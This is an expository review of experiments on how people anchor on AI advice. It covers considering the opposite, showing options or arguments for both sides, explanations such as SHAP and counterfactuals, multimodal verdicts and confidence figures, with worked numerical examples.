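A person who consults several AI systems sees an alternative only when the systems disagree. They can also look for reasons against the answer they have, even if nobody has proposed another. Psychologists call this "considering the opposite" and tested it on ordinary anchors long before designers thought of building it into AI systems.

### Arguing against an anchor

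In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tried the strategy on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to each expert's workplace and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He gave the car's year and mileage, let the expert inspect it, and mentioned that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 Marks (to half of the experts) or about 5,000 (to the other half). He then asked whether this price was too high or too low, and what the car was worth. Before asking for the valuation, he told half of the experts in each group that a friend thought the price was too low (if he had suggested 2,800) or too high (if he had suggested 5,000), and asked for arguments against the price he had suggested.

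Without the extra question, the valuations averaged 3,563 Marks after the high suggestion and 2,520 after the low one. The gap of 1,043 Marks gives an anchoring index of 0.47. Among the experts who named counter-arguments, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347 Marks and an index of 0.16.

Mussweiler and Strack's selective-accessibility account explains why this should work. If considering a price of 5,000 Marks mainly brings to mind facts that justify it, asking for arguments against it brings up facts that don't. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe more direct evidence of this skewed recall. People who had considered whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 Marks recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster than people who had considered 20,000 Marks, who were faster with words for cheap cars.

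Warning people to be careful does not fix this. To correct for an anchor by effort alone, they need to know which way it has moved them and how far. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, neither prizes for accuracy nor explicit warnings reduced anchoring in earlier experiments, even when the warning gave the direction of the bias. Like the real-estate agents, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years on the bench were susceptible. They considered a demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, and gave sentences almost eight months longer after the higher demand.

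The car experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to AI advice. First, the experts who gave counter-arguments had also heard the friend's opinion that the price was wrong, and they may have adjusted their valuations partly for that reason. Second, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer claim that people who consider the opposite need not know the direction of the bias, but here the experimenter told them.

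The other is that both suggested prices were deliberately wrong. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would pay 3,300 Marks for the car and charge 4,500, and the experimenters set the anchors 500 Marks below and above that range. Arguing against either anchor could therefore only push people in a sensible direction. The experiment didn't test what happens when people argue against a correct number, which also matters for a remedy meant for AI answers that are mostly right.

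In a second experiment, the same researchers asked 31 students how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next election and how likely Oskar Lafontaine was to be nominated as a candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, figures the researchers described as random. Some then listed three arguments for the event, some listed three against it, and the rest listed none.

The arguments did not cancel the anchor's effect. Without arguments, estimates after the high anchor were 0.76 standard deviations above those after the low one. Arguments for the event raised estimates after both anchors and arguments against it lowered them, while the gap between the anchors did not change significantly. The effects of the anchor and the arguments seemed to add together, so arguing against the anchor could overcorrect. Students who had seen 80% and argued against the event gave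 estimates 0.26 standard deviations below average, while those who had seen 20% and argued for it were 0.12 above, so the high anchor now went with the lower estimates. With only about ten students in each group, this reversal may be chance, but it illustrates the researchers' warning, given in a note, that considering the opposite can distort a judgment that was accurate before.

If the strategy pushes people away from every AI answer by the same amount, it is just general scepticism, and it fails the break-even test whenever the AI is usually right. It would be selective if people found it harder to argue against right answers than against wrong ones. The car experiment offers some support for this, because the experts found an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low price, which was much closer to their own valuation. People who know a subject may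 run out of objections to a plausible figure and so stay near it.

### Leaving the opposing case to the AI

Thinking of counter-arguments takes effort, and a person who knows little about a subject may be unable to think of any. An AI system can supply them in several ways. Suppose a doctor is examining a breathless patient, and a conventional system would simply answer "pneumonia".

The system could list pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung without recommending any of them. The doctor would see that there are several possible diagnoses, but she would still have to work out how likely each one is and whether the right one is missing from the list.

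Or it could argue for each answer, with one passage on why the patient has pneumonia and another on why it is heart failure. The doctor then sees evidence that a single answer would have left out, without having to recall it herself, but she has to check whether the claims are true and decide which matter most. She can no longer infer much from the number of arguments on each side, because a language model asked for three objections will usually produce three, whether the answer is right or wrong. The mechanics' difficulty in finding fault with a plausible price was informative, and the doctor loses that information when a machine comes up with the objections.

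A devil's advocate presents the recommendation along with arguments against it. The doctor reads that pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, then sees the findings that don't fit, such as the absence of a fever. This is the closest equivalent to the question the mechanics answered. Since a devil's advocate objects to every recommendation, the doctor has to judge whether an objection is serious or merely the best one available. Designers can also have it argue against the user's own choice, which may correct a bad first impression or talk the user out of a good one.

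In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed another approach, which he calls evaluative AI. It starts from the user's hypotheses and makes no recommendation. If the doctor suspects heart failure, the system sets out the evidence for and against it, and she can then ask for the same on pneumonia. She has no AI answer to anchor on, and the evidence against her suspicion should make it harder for her merely to confirm it. But she still has considerable work to do in deciding which hypotheses to examine, when to stop, and how to weigh the evidence, and she may not ask about a blood clot if it never occurs to her.

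De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, argue that designs of this kind may backfire. Reading arguments for and against each option is hard work, and people under a heavy mental load are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer even when it is wrong. They add that people may take in only the parts of an explanation that fit what they already believe. They base these claims on earlier research and did not test them, but a recent experiment with doctors offers some evidence on whether the claims hold.

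### Options for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. In complicated cases, they often disagree about how much of each to give. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system would help, and whether it should recommend one treatment or offer several.

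Their system finds 100 earlier patients who resemble the current one and compares death rates among those who received each of twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices appeared better overall than the treating doctors' choices, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then wrote up six complex cases for an experiment with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each physician treated four to six of these patients on paper, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments. Five specialists had rated every treatment beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

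The researchers assigned each physician at random to one of three kinds of advice. One group saw a single recommended treatment, the one with the lowest estimated risk of death. A second group saw "options to consider", the two or three treatments with the lowest risk, and a third saw "options to avoid", the one to three with the highest. Each physician also treated one patient without advice, and 47.1% of those treatment choices were optimal.

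| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice | Share choosing a treatment the AI listed, without and with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 8.0%, 26.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 15.6%, 38.5% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 10.2%, 4.6% |

Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the opposite order, because earlier research suggested that less prescriptive advice would leave doctors more room to reason and protect them from bad recommendations. The only significant difference was between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid. The recommendation's lead over the options to consider, and over no advice, could be due to chance. These results don't show that a list of options makes decisions worse, but they don't support the idea that it improves them.

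Listing options to consider did not prevent over-reliance either. When this advice was poor, physicians who saw the list chose one of the listed treatments 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. The two or three suggestions gave physicians more to think about, but the list also anchored them by making other treatments seem less worth considering.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation also chose it more often than they would have unaided, whether it was good or bad. But they used bad advice differently, tending to move to a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the vasopressors. In these cases, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reassess the patient and then adapt the recommendation. With only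 six cases, though, the benefit of moving to a neighbouring treatment may be due in large part to where the best treatments happened to lie.

The first row of the table suggests another reason for the result. Unaided physicians chose the AI's recommended treatment only 8% of the time, so for most of them the recommendation itself challenged the plan they would otherwise have followed, much as the friend's remark challenged the price of the car. In simpler cases, where most physicians would have made the same choice as the AI, a single recommendation would not challenge their plans, and a list might be the only source of alternatives. The experiment did not include such cases.

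The physicians' comments fit this interpretation, although few raised these points. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case or look at it again, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. Eight wrote that the advice added to their burden; three of them had seen options to consider and five had seen options to avoid. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

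Sivaraman and colleagues infer from these comments that the two lists took more mental effort and drew attention away from the patient. This is plausible and close to what de Brito Duarte and Campos feared, but Sivaraman's team did not measure attention, and the physicians rated the three displays about equally usable.

### Arguments for both answers

The sepsis lists gave physicians alternatives with hardly any argument. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a chat assistant experiment to test a display that argued for every answer. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do.

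The researchers gave 192 online participants four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could be expected to know the right one. Participants first gave a probability for each answer on their own. Half of them then read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. All participants then questioned a model in an open conversation, where they could ask directly for its answer, before giving a final probability. The researchers used OpenAI models from 2023 and chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each participant's four, which gives a break-even ratio of 3. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

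Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The difference was not significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by copying its answer to every question.

When the model was wrong, participants who had read arguments for both sides were significantly more accurate than those who had not, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the model was right. If there really was no loss, the overall difference of four percentage points implies a gain of about 16 points on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong. The arguments would then help people reject wrong answers without leading them to reject right ones, which is what a remedy for anchoring needs to do. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

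The results on another of their measures were less favourable. Participants who had read both arguments shifted their probabilities less towards the model's answer, but there was no sign that this difference was greater when the model was wrong. By that measure, the arguments made people more sceptical in general. The model also did not always repeat its wrong answer in conversation. Across both groups, participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where its direct answer was wrong, and in 20 of these the model had argued for the right answer when they questioned it.

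In an earlier experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues discuss, the judges were weaker language models instead of people. Some judges saw only a stronger model's argument for the answer it preferred, while others also saw an argument for the alternative. Seeing both arguments made judges more accurate when the stronger model preferred the wrong answer and less accurate when it preferred the right one, with no consistent gain overall. Adding the second argument becomes less worthwhile as models improve, because they prefer the wrong answer less often.

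Users who see arguments on both sides still have to check the facts, and an AI may be able to help with that too. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers examine a model's answers to 48 questions, three quarters of which it had answered correctly. They spent about 20 minutes on each question, using the web but no other AI. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model and ranked by importance. For a translation into Lojban, for instance, the list included the exact meaning of the one word that differed between the two answers.

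The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Yet subject experts thought that every list for a wrong answer contained at least one point likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, although often fewer than half of the points were likely to do so. In both groups, web research made participants more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who looks up a claim with the AI's answer already in mind may find more reasons to believe that answer.

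### When both sides look equally good

Displaying two sides of a question risks what critics of journalism call false balance. If a reporter gives a well-supported view and a weak one equal space, readers may conclude that experts are evenly divided. A language model can create the same impression more easily because it can write a fluent case for almost anything.

Hiding an AI's recommendation improves decisions only if people who read the arguments for each option choose correctly more often than the AI does. Suppose an AI thinks a breathless patient has pneumonia, and is right in 90% of such cases. If it presents equally polished arguments for pneumonia and heart failure without saying which it favours, a doctor who finds them equally convincing can only guess between them. Even if she picks the right diagnosis 70% of the time after reading both, she would have been right about 90% of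 the time by following the AI's recommendation.

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment allows a rough check on whether reading arguments on both sides made people too doubtful. If someone has no idea of the answer and learns that a model is right three times out of four, they should triple the odds they give the model's answer. Participants who had not read the two arguments multiplied those odds by about 5 on average, while those who had read them multiplied the odds by about 2.9. The average shift among those who read the arguments was therefore close to what the model's record justified, although they did not know the exact record and the conversations gave them other evidence.

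Still, their final probabilities scored significantly worse than those of participants who had not read the arguments, as measured by the Brier score, which compares stated probabilities with actual outcomes. Presumably they had become more doubtful of some correct answers, which is the harm false balance does. Recchia and colleagues note that confidently trusting the model scores well when it is usually right, and that the result may not hold in other settings.

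The presentation of a case can matter as well as its strength. In debates between AI systems, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a preprint from Brown University, that presentation moved verdicts in such debates by 8.6 percentage points on average, although the effect for anchoring alone was not significant.

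An AI can counter false balance by saying which side it thinks is stronger, and by how much. But this brings back the anchor that the second side was supposed to weaken, so a designer has to choose how much of each problem to accept. The choice depends on the AI's accuracy and the user's knowledge. A specialist who can spot a bad argument loses little without the AI's recommendation, but a lay person asking a highly accurate system about a point of law could be much worse off without it.

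Sivaraman and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system shows its recommendation first and lets the user open the alternatives on request. It could also flag complex cases and present its advice differently in those. Showing alternatives only on request would spare people the effort of weighing two sides when the answer is clear, but many may never open them, just as many of Liu and Sinchaisri's participants never obtained the second AI's advice. People are also least likely to ask for an opposing argument when the first answer seems convincing, even if it is wrong.

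## Explaining the AI's answer

An AI system can also recommend a single answer and give its reasons. A user who sees the reasons may notice a bad one, for instance that a car valuation relies on a mileage figure with an extra digit. But reasons may make an answer more convincing whether or not it is right. The German car experts moved away from a suggested price after naming arguments against it, whereas an explanation normally supplies arguments in favour.

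### What explanations show

In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) used a real advert for an Opel Corsa, a small car, with an asking price of 7,500 euros. Their model predicted a fair price of 5,193 euros. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose a similar model considers only age and mileage and values the Corsa at 5,200 euros. A buyer who wonders why this is so far below the asking price could get several kinds of explanation.

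A feature attribution lists how much each input contributed to the prediction. SHAP, a common method, takes the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Suppose the average for small cars is 8,700 euros and the model predicts 5,200 for the Corsa, a difference of 3,500. From the car's age alone it would predict 6,400 euros, and from the mileage alone 6,900. If age is counted first, it accounts for 2,300 euros of the difference and mileage for the remaining 1,200. If mileage is counted first, it accounts for 1,800 and age for 1,700. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so it attributes −2,000 euros to age and −1,500 to mileage.

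The buyer learns from this list which factors the model used and which mattered most. If she has seen rust on the car and the list does not include the car's condition, she knows that the prediction does not account for the rust. But she cannot tell from the list whether 1,500 euros is a sensible deduction for the mileage.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. Haag and colleagues' system rated a car's asking price as fair if it was within 10% of the model's prediction. The buyer might read that if the car were six years newer, the model would predict 6,900 euros and the asking price would be fair. An odd counterfactual, such as one in which higher mileage raises the car's value, could expose a fault in the model. However, many different changes could lead to the same result, and the one shown may be unrelated to the model's mistake.

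A language model can write a rationale in ordinary prose, for example that the Corsa is old, has a high mileage and has rust around the wheel arches, so 7,500 euros is too much. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model generates a rationale as it generates any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, not by recording the calculations behind its answer. If the model gives its answer first, it is likely to follow with a plausible argument for that answer, even if something else determined the answer. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer but may still leave out other influences.

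The model may have mentioned the Corsa's rust without using the photograph in its valuation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that accept both images and text largely ignored the image and answered from patterns in language. A model's accuracy does not show which input it relied on. Feature attributions are an imperfect record of this, since different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

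### The seller's anchor and the AI's own

Haag and colleagues studied whether an AI can protect people from an anchor set by someone else. They asked 390 people in Germany to estimate the market price of six used cars. The adverts included the seller's asking price in one experiment, with 260 participants, but not in the other, with 130. Some adverts also appeared with a banner for a garage costing 60,000 euros.

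The asking price raised the average estimate from 9,419 euros, without any anchor, to 10,925. The garage banner alone raised it to 10,419, but made no detectable difference when the asking price was also shown.

In the experiment with asking prices, some participants also saw a traffic light that compared the asking price with the model's prediction. The light was green for a difference of up to 10%, yellow for up to 20% and red above that. Others saw a SHAP plot, both aids, or neither. Haag and colleagues conclude that the traffic light, with or without the SHAP plot, reduced the harmful effect of an unfair asking price. The SHAP plot alone had no significant effect on anchoring.

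Their regression gives weaker support for this conclusion than it first appears to. When the light was green, participants' estimates were 1,917 euros closer to the asking price than those of participants without support, and 2,659 euros closer if they also saw the SHAP plot. This is reasonable, because a green light means the asking price is about right. When the light was red, estimates should have moved away from the asking price, but they were only 459 euros further from it with the light alone and 114 euros further with both aids. The standard errors of these two differences are over 800 euros, so both could easily be due to chance. The conclusion depends on the difference between the green-light and red-light results, and the experiment doesn't clearly show that a red light made participants anchor less on an unfair price.

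Even a clear effect would not show that explanations reduce anchoring on the AI's own answer. In this experiment, the AI's advice competed with the seller's price, so moving towards the AI's answer looked like an improvement. Haag and colleagues also treated the model's prediction as the true market price when they measured accuracy, so an estimate equal to the prediction counted as perfect, even though the model's predictions were off by 10% on average in tests on other adverts. To find out whether explanations help people resist a wrong AI answer, researchers need an AI that is sometimes wrong and a separate record of the correct answers.

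### Explanations that expose a mistake

They also need to distinguish better judgment from greater deference. Suppose an explanation makes people switch to the AI's answer in an extra share t of the cases where they disagree with it, regardless of who is right. In a yes-or-no task, they gain when the AI is right and they are wrong, and lose when it is the other way round. If q is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's, the chance of the first kind of disagreement minus the chance of the second is always q − h, so accuracy changes by

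t × (q − h)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time and t = 0.3, accuracy rises by six percentage points, even though the person has become no better at spotting mistakes. If the person is also right 80% of the time, accuracy does not rise.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. They therefore tested people with an AI about as accurate as they were, on three datasets. People and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not increase this advantage, but they made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

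People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2024 survey, cites several studies in which explanations raised trust regardless of their content. It also reports that both AI experts and novices had unwarranted faith in numbers, so technical knowledge may not protect people from this effect.

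In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Someone with an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or solve the task alone. If a correct answer is worth B and the AI is right with probability q, accepting is worth qB on average. A check that always reveals the right answer is worth B minus the effort it takes, so it is better than accepting only if that effort is less than (1 − q)B. Checking must also take less effort than solving the task alone. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough, but many explanations take about as much effort to check as the original task takes to solve.

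Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 participants, most of whom had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot tests. Sometimes the AI also explained its suggestion by highlighting a route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

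In the first study, highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which are much harder to solve alone. Participants who saw the highlighted route were also more accurate in the large mazes, so any accuracy they lost by rejecting the AI's right answers must have been smaller than what they gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

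The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted route. It was no different from over-reliance with no explanation, which counts against the idea that any explanation raises trust. In a third study, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

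In the fourth study, participants accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This fits the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a perfect check adds an average of 10 cents per answer at the higher reward and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

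These studies show that explanations can reduce over-reliance without cognitive forcing, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. The SHAP list for the Corsa offers no such proof. To judge whether a 1,500-euro deduction for mileage is too large, the buyer must know how mileage affects prices, and if she knew that, she could probably value the car herself.

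Prices of similar cars might be easier for her to check. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which participants thought aloud while using an AI's explanations. Graphs of feature contributions led to anchoring, but examples did not, apparently because participants used them to assess the prediction. Three similar Corsas that sold for about 5,000 euros would be evidence about the market as well as about the model, provided the system did not choose them to support its answer.

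### What the AI adds to the user's knowledge

An explanation could also focus on what the user is likely to have missed. If the buyer has already allowed for the Corsa's age, an explanation that age lowered the prediction tells her little, and she may count it twice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of SHAP that highlights information missing from people's own judgments.

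One study first collected house-price estimates from people who had no AI help. It then calculated how much a perfectly rational decision-maker who knew such an estimate could gain by also learning the AI's prediction, and divided this gain among the features of the house with the kind of averaging SHAP uses. A feature that strongly affects the prediction gets a small share if people's estimates already reflect it.

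In one experiment, 421 people in the United States estimated the prices of twelve houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Everyone saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features, including the two that participants could not interpret. The other used only the four they could understand. Both had an average error of about 14%. Participants saw either no explanation, the ordinary SHAP list, or the same list with highlights on features where the AI had something to add.

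| AI and explanation | Fall in participants' error (percentage points) | Average distance of final estimate from the AI's (% of sale price) |
|---|---|---|
| Six features, no explanation | 5.96 | 22.6 |
| Six features, SHAP | 5.88 | 21.1 |
| Six features, SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 30.3 |
| Four features, no explanation | 6.33 | 25.9 |
| Four features, SHAP | 6.22 | 20.3 |
| Four features, SHAP with highlights | 5.31 | 20.6 |

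With both AIs, people who saw the ordinary SHAP list ended up closer to the AI's prediction than people who saw no explanation, but their errors didn't fall any more than the other group's. The explanations seem to have increased the AI's influence without making people more accurate.

The highlights helped only when the AI had substantial information to add. With the six-feature AI, participants who saw them improved more than the other two groups and stayed further from the AI's predictions. With the four-feature AI, they improved less than either of the other groups and were about as close to the predictions as people with the ordinary list.

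The evidence on anchoring is also weak. Guo and colleagues report the distances without a significance test, and a few extreme cases inflate the figure of 30.3%; three quarters of the estimates in that group have a smaller distance. They found the improvement in accuracy with the six-feature AI statistically significant, but their test treats each participant's twelve estimates as independent, which overstates the certainty. They also created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features, so they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. In practice, a designer would need to know what a particular user had overlooked, which would differ between a specialist and a first-time buyer.

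### Splitting the advice into its parts

Mishra and colleagues tested another form of transparency, for models that combine several kinds of data. A valuation based on both photographs and specifications doesn't show whether the two suggested similar prices. If the Corsa looks well kept in the photographs but its specifications suggest a low price, a buyer might want to know that before trusting the valuation.

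The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge whether the asking prices in used-car adverts were reasonable or too high, and give a short reason. It judged each advert in three separate requests, using only the photographs, only the specifications, or both. Three car experts provided the correct answers. The 240 participants, none of them car professionals, each judged 16 adverts with the AI's overall advice on the screen. Some groups also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and specifications, written explanations, or both.

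The researchers chose the adverts so that the overall advice was right exactly 75% of the time, whether the separate verdicts agreed or conflicted. In a yes-or-no task like this, appropriate reliance is the same as accuracy.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
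| With an explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mainly because participants followed the AI more often, not because they became better at telling right advice from wrong. Between the first and last rows, they followed 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice. Accuracy rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points). With an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have reduced accuracy.

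Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI, so even the best group lost about eight percentage points by overriding it. Across all groups, participants overrode 28% of right advice (20.8 of every 75 cases) and 39% of wrong advice (9.7 of every 25). They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but to do better than the AI they would have had to override wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice. The actual ratio was 1.4, and more than two thirds of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

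Explanations significantly improved appropriate reliance in the planned analysis. The separate verdicts produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Explanations did not increase the rate at which people caught wrong advice, nor did they clearly reduce it. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI depended on whether the AI was right.

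When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants therefore treated agreement as confirmation, much as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did with unanimous panels, although here agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

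This is understandable, since nobody had told them that agreement was uninformative and they received no feedback that could have taught them. Agreement is often good evidence, as it was with those panels, but it is weaker evidence when both verdicts come from the same model.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, with an explanation of why they differ and what the conflict implies for reliability. In their experiment, each written reason defended one verdict and did not help participants choose between them. Their proposal would avoid falsely reassuring users when the verdicts agree, but it works only if conflicts predict mistakes, and they have not yet tested it.

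### First impressions of a system

Users may also already have an opinion of the AI when they read its explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* summarises a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which users anchored on their early experience with a system. People who first encountered its strengths were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors than people who did not. They seem to have adjusted their good first impression too little when the system later made mistakes.

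*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites a related study in which the order of right and wrong predictions affected people's understanding of a system and their performance with it more than explanations did. A buyer who has seen a valuation tool price three familiar cars correctly may therefore accept its figure for the Corsa without reading its explanation. Showing people a mix of the tool's successes and typical failures at the start might give them a better starting point, although a bad early impression could presumably make them reject too many right answers.

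### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis that Collins cites against the idea that people anchor too much on AI. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI generally did worse than the better of the two alone, as Collins points out, but on average they did better than people working without one.

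Neither explaining the AI's answers nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on these features and more on how people and AI systems divide the work.

This is good evidence against expecting much from simply adding an explanation. It does not rule out benefits in particular cases, because the experiments it compares also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Easily checked routes through a maze and hard-to-check lists of numbers both count as explanations, so a benefit from one could disappear in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on such differences, but they had too few studies to detect this. Most of the experiments also predate the wide use of chatbots, whose explanations users can question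 in conversation.

Haag and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, as evidence that support with explanations improves performance, while Mishra and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations add nothing to the AI's prediction. Both can be true because the comparisons differ. People may do better with an explained prediction than with no help, and just as well with the prediction alone.

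In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, the relative accuracy of the person and the AI mattered much more than explanations did. They describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. An explanation may likewise be most useful to someone who already knows enough to find fault with it.

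## Showing confidence, sources and warnings

A buyer who knows too little to find fault with a car valuation may still want to know how far to trust it. A system can help by showing a confidence figure, linking to its sources, or warning her about its errors and biases.

### What a confidence figure can do

Unlike general scepticism, a confidence figure could show people which answers to doubt. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and the other 40 with 65%. Its confidence is well calibrated, meaning it matches how often the AI is right, so 54 of the 60 more confident answers and 26 of the other 40 are correct.

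The break-even ratio is 4 across all hundred answers, 9 for the confident ones and only about 1.9 (0.65/0.35) for the doubtful ones. A user who overrides the AI only on the doubtful answers therefore needs much less skill at spotting mistakes.

Suppose the user is right 75% of the time on her own, whatever the AI's confidence. Out of 100 questions, she would get 75 right alone and 80 by accepting every AI answer. If she accepts the 60 confident answers, of which 54 are right, and decides the other 40 questions herself, she gets 54 + 30 = 84. Low confidence isn't a sufficient reason to reject an answer, though. If she were right only 60% of the time, she would get 24 of those 40 questions right herself and 26 by accepting the AI's answers.

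The gain disappears when the figures are misleading:

| AI's confidence (60 answers, 40 answers) | Correct AI answers in each group | What the user does | Questions she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 65% (well calibrated) | 54, 26 | Accepts the 60, decides the 40 herself | 84 |
| 99%, 85% (overconfident) | 54, 26 | Accepts all the answers | 80 |
| 90%, 65% (unrelated to accuracy) | 48, 32 | Accepts the 60, decides the 40 herself | 78 |

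The overconfident AI's stated confidence is higher than the user's own reliability on every question, so she never overrules it. When the AI's stated confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, she does worse than if she had seen no confidence figures and accepted every answer.

Overconfident figures can still help someone who has learned from experience that answers marked "85%" are right about 65% of the time. On the other hand, an AI that gave every answer 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but the user couldn't tell from its figures which answers to doubt.

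### Confidence figures in experiments

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six interface designs. The 108 participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one that would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. They made twenty such choices, deciding first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of additional support. Eighteen participants received each kind of support.

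The AI was right in 1,674 of the 2,160 choices (77.5%). Participants who had started with the right meal gave it up in 94 of 203 cases (46%) when the AI was wrong, and those who had started with the wrong meal switched in 200 of 481 cases (42%) when it was right. They were therefore about as likely to give up a right answer after a wrong suggestion as a wrong answer after a right one. Because the AI was right more often than they were, their accuracy still rose, but only from 64.6% to 67.5%.

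Confidence levels were the addition with the clearest benefit. Participants who saw them became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004). Chen and colleagues also report that these participants followed more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones, but do not give the follow rates.

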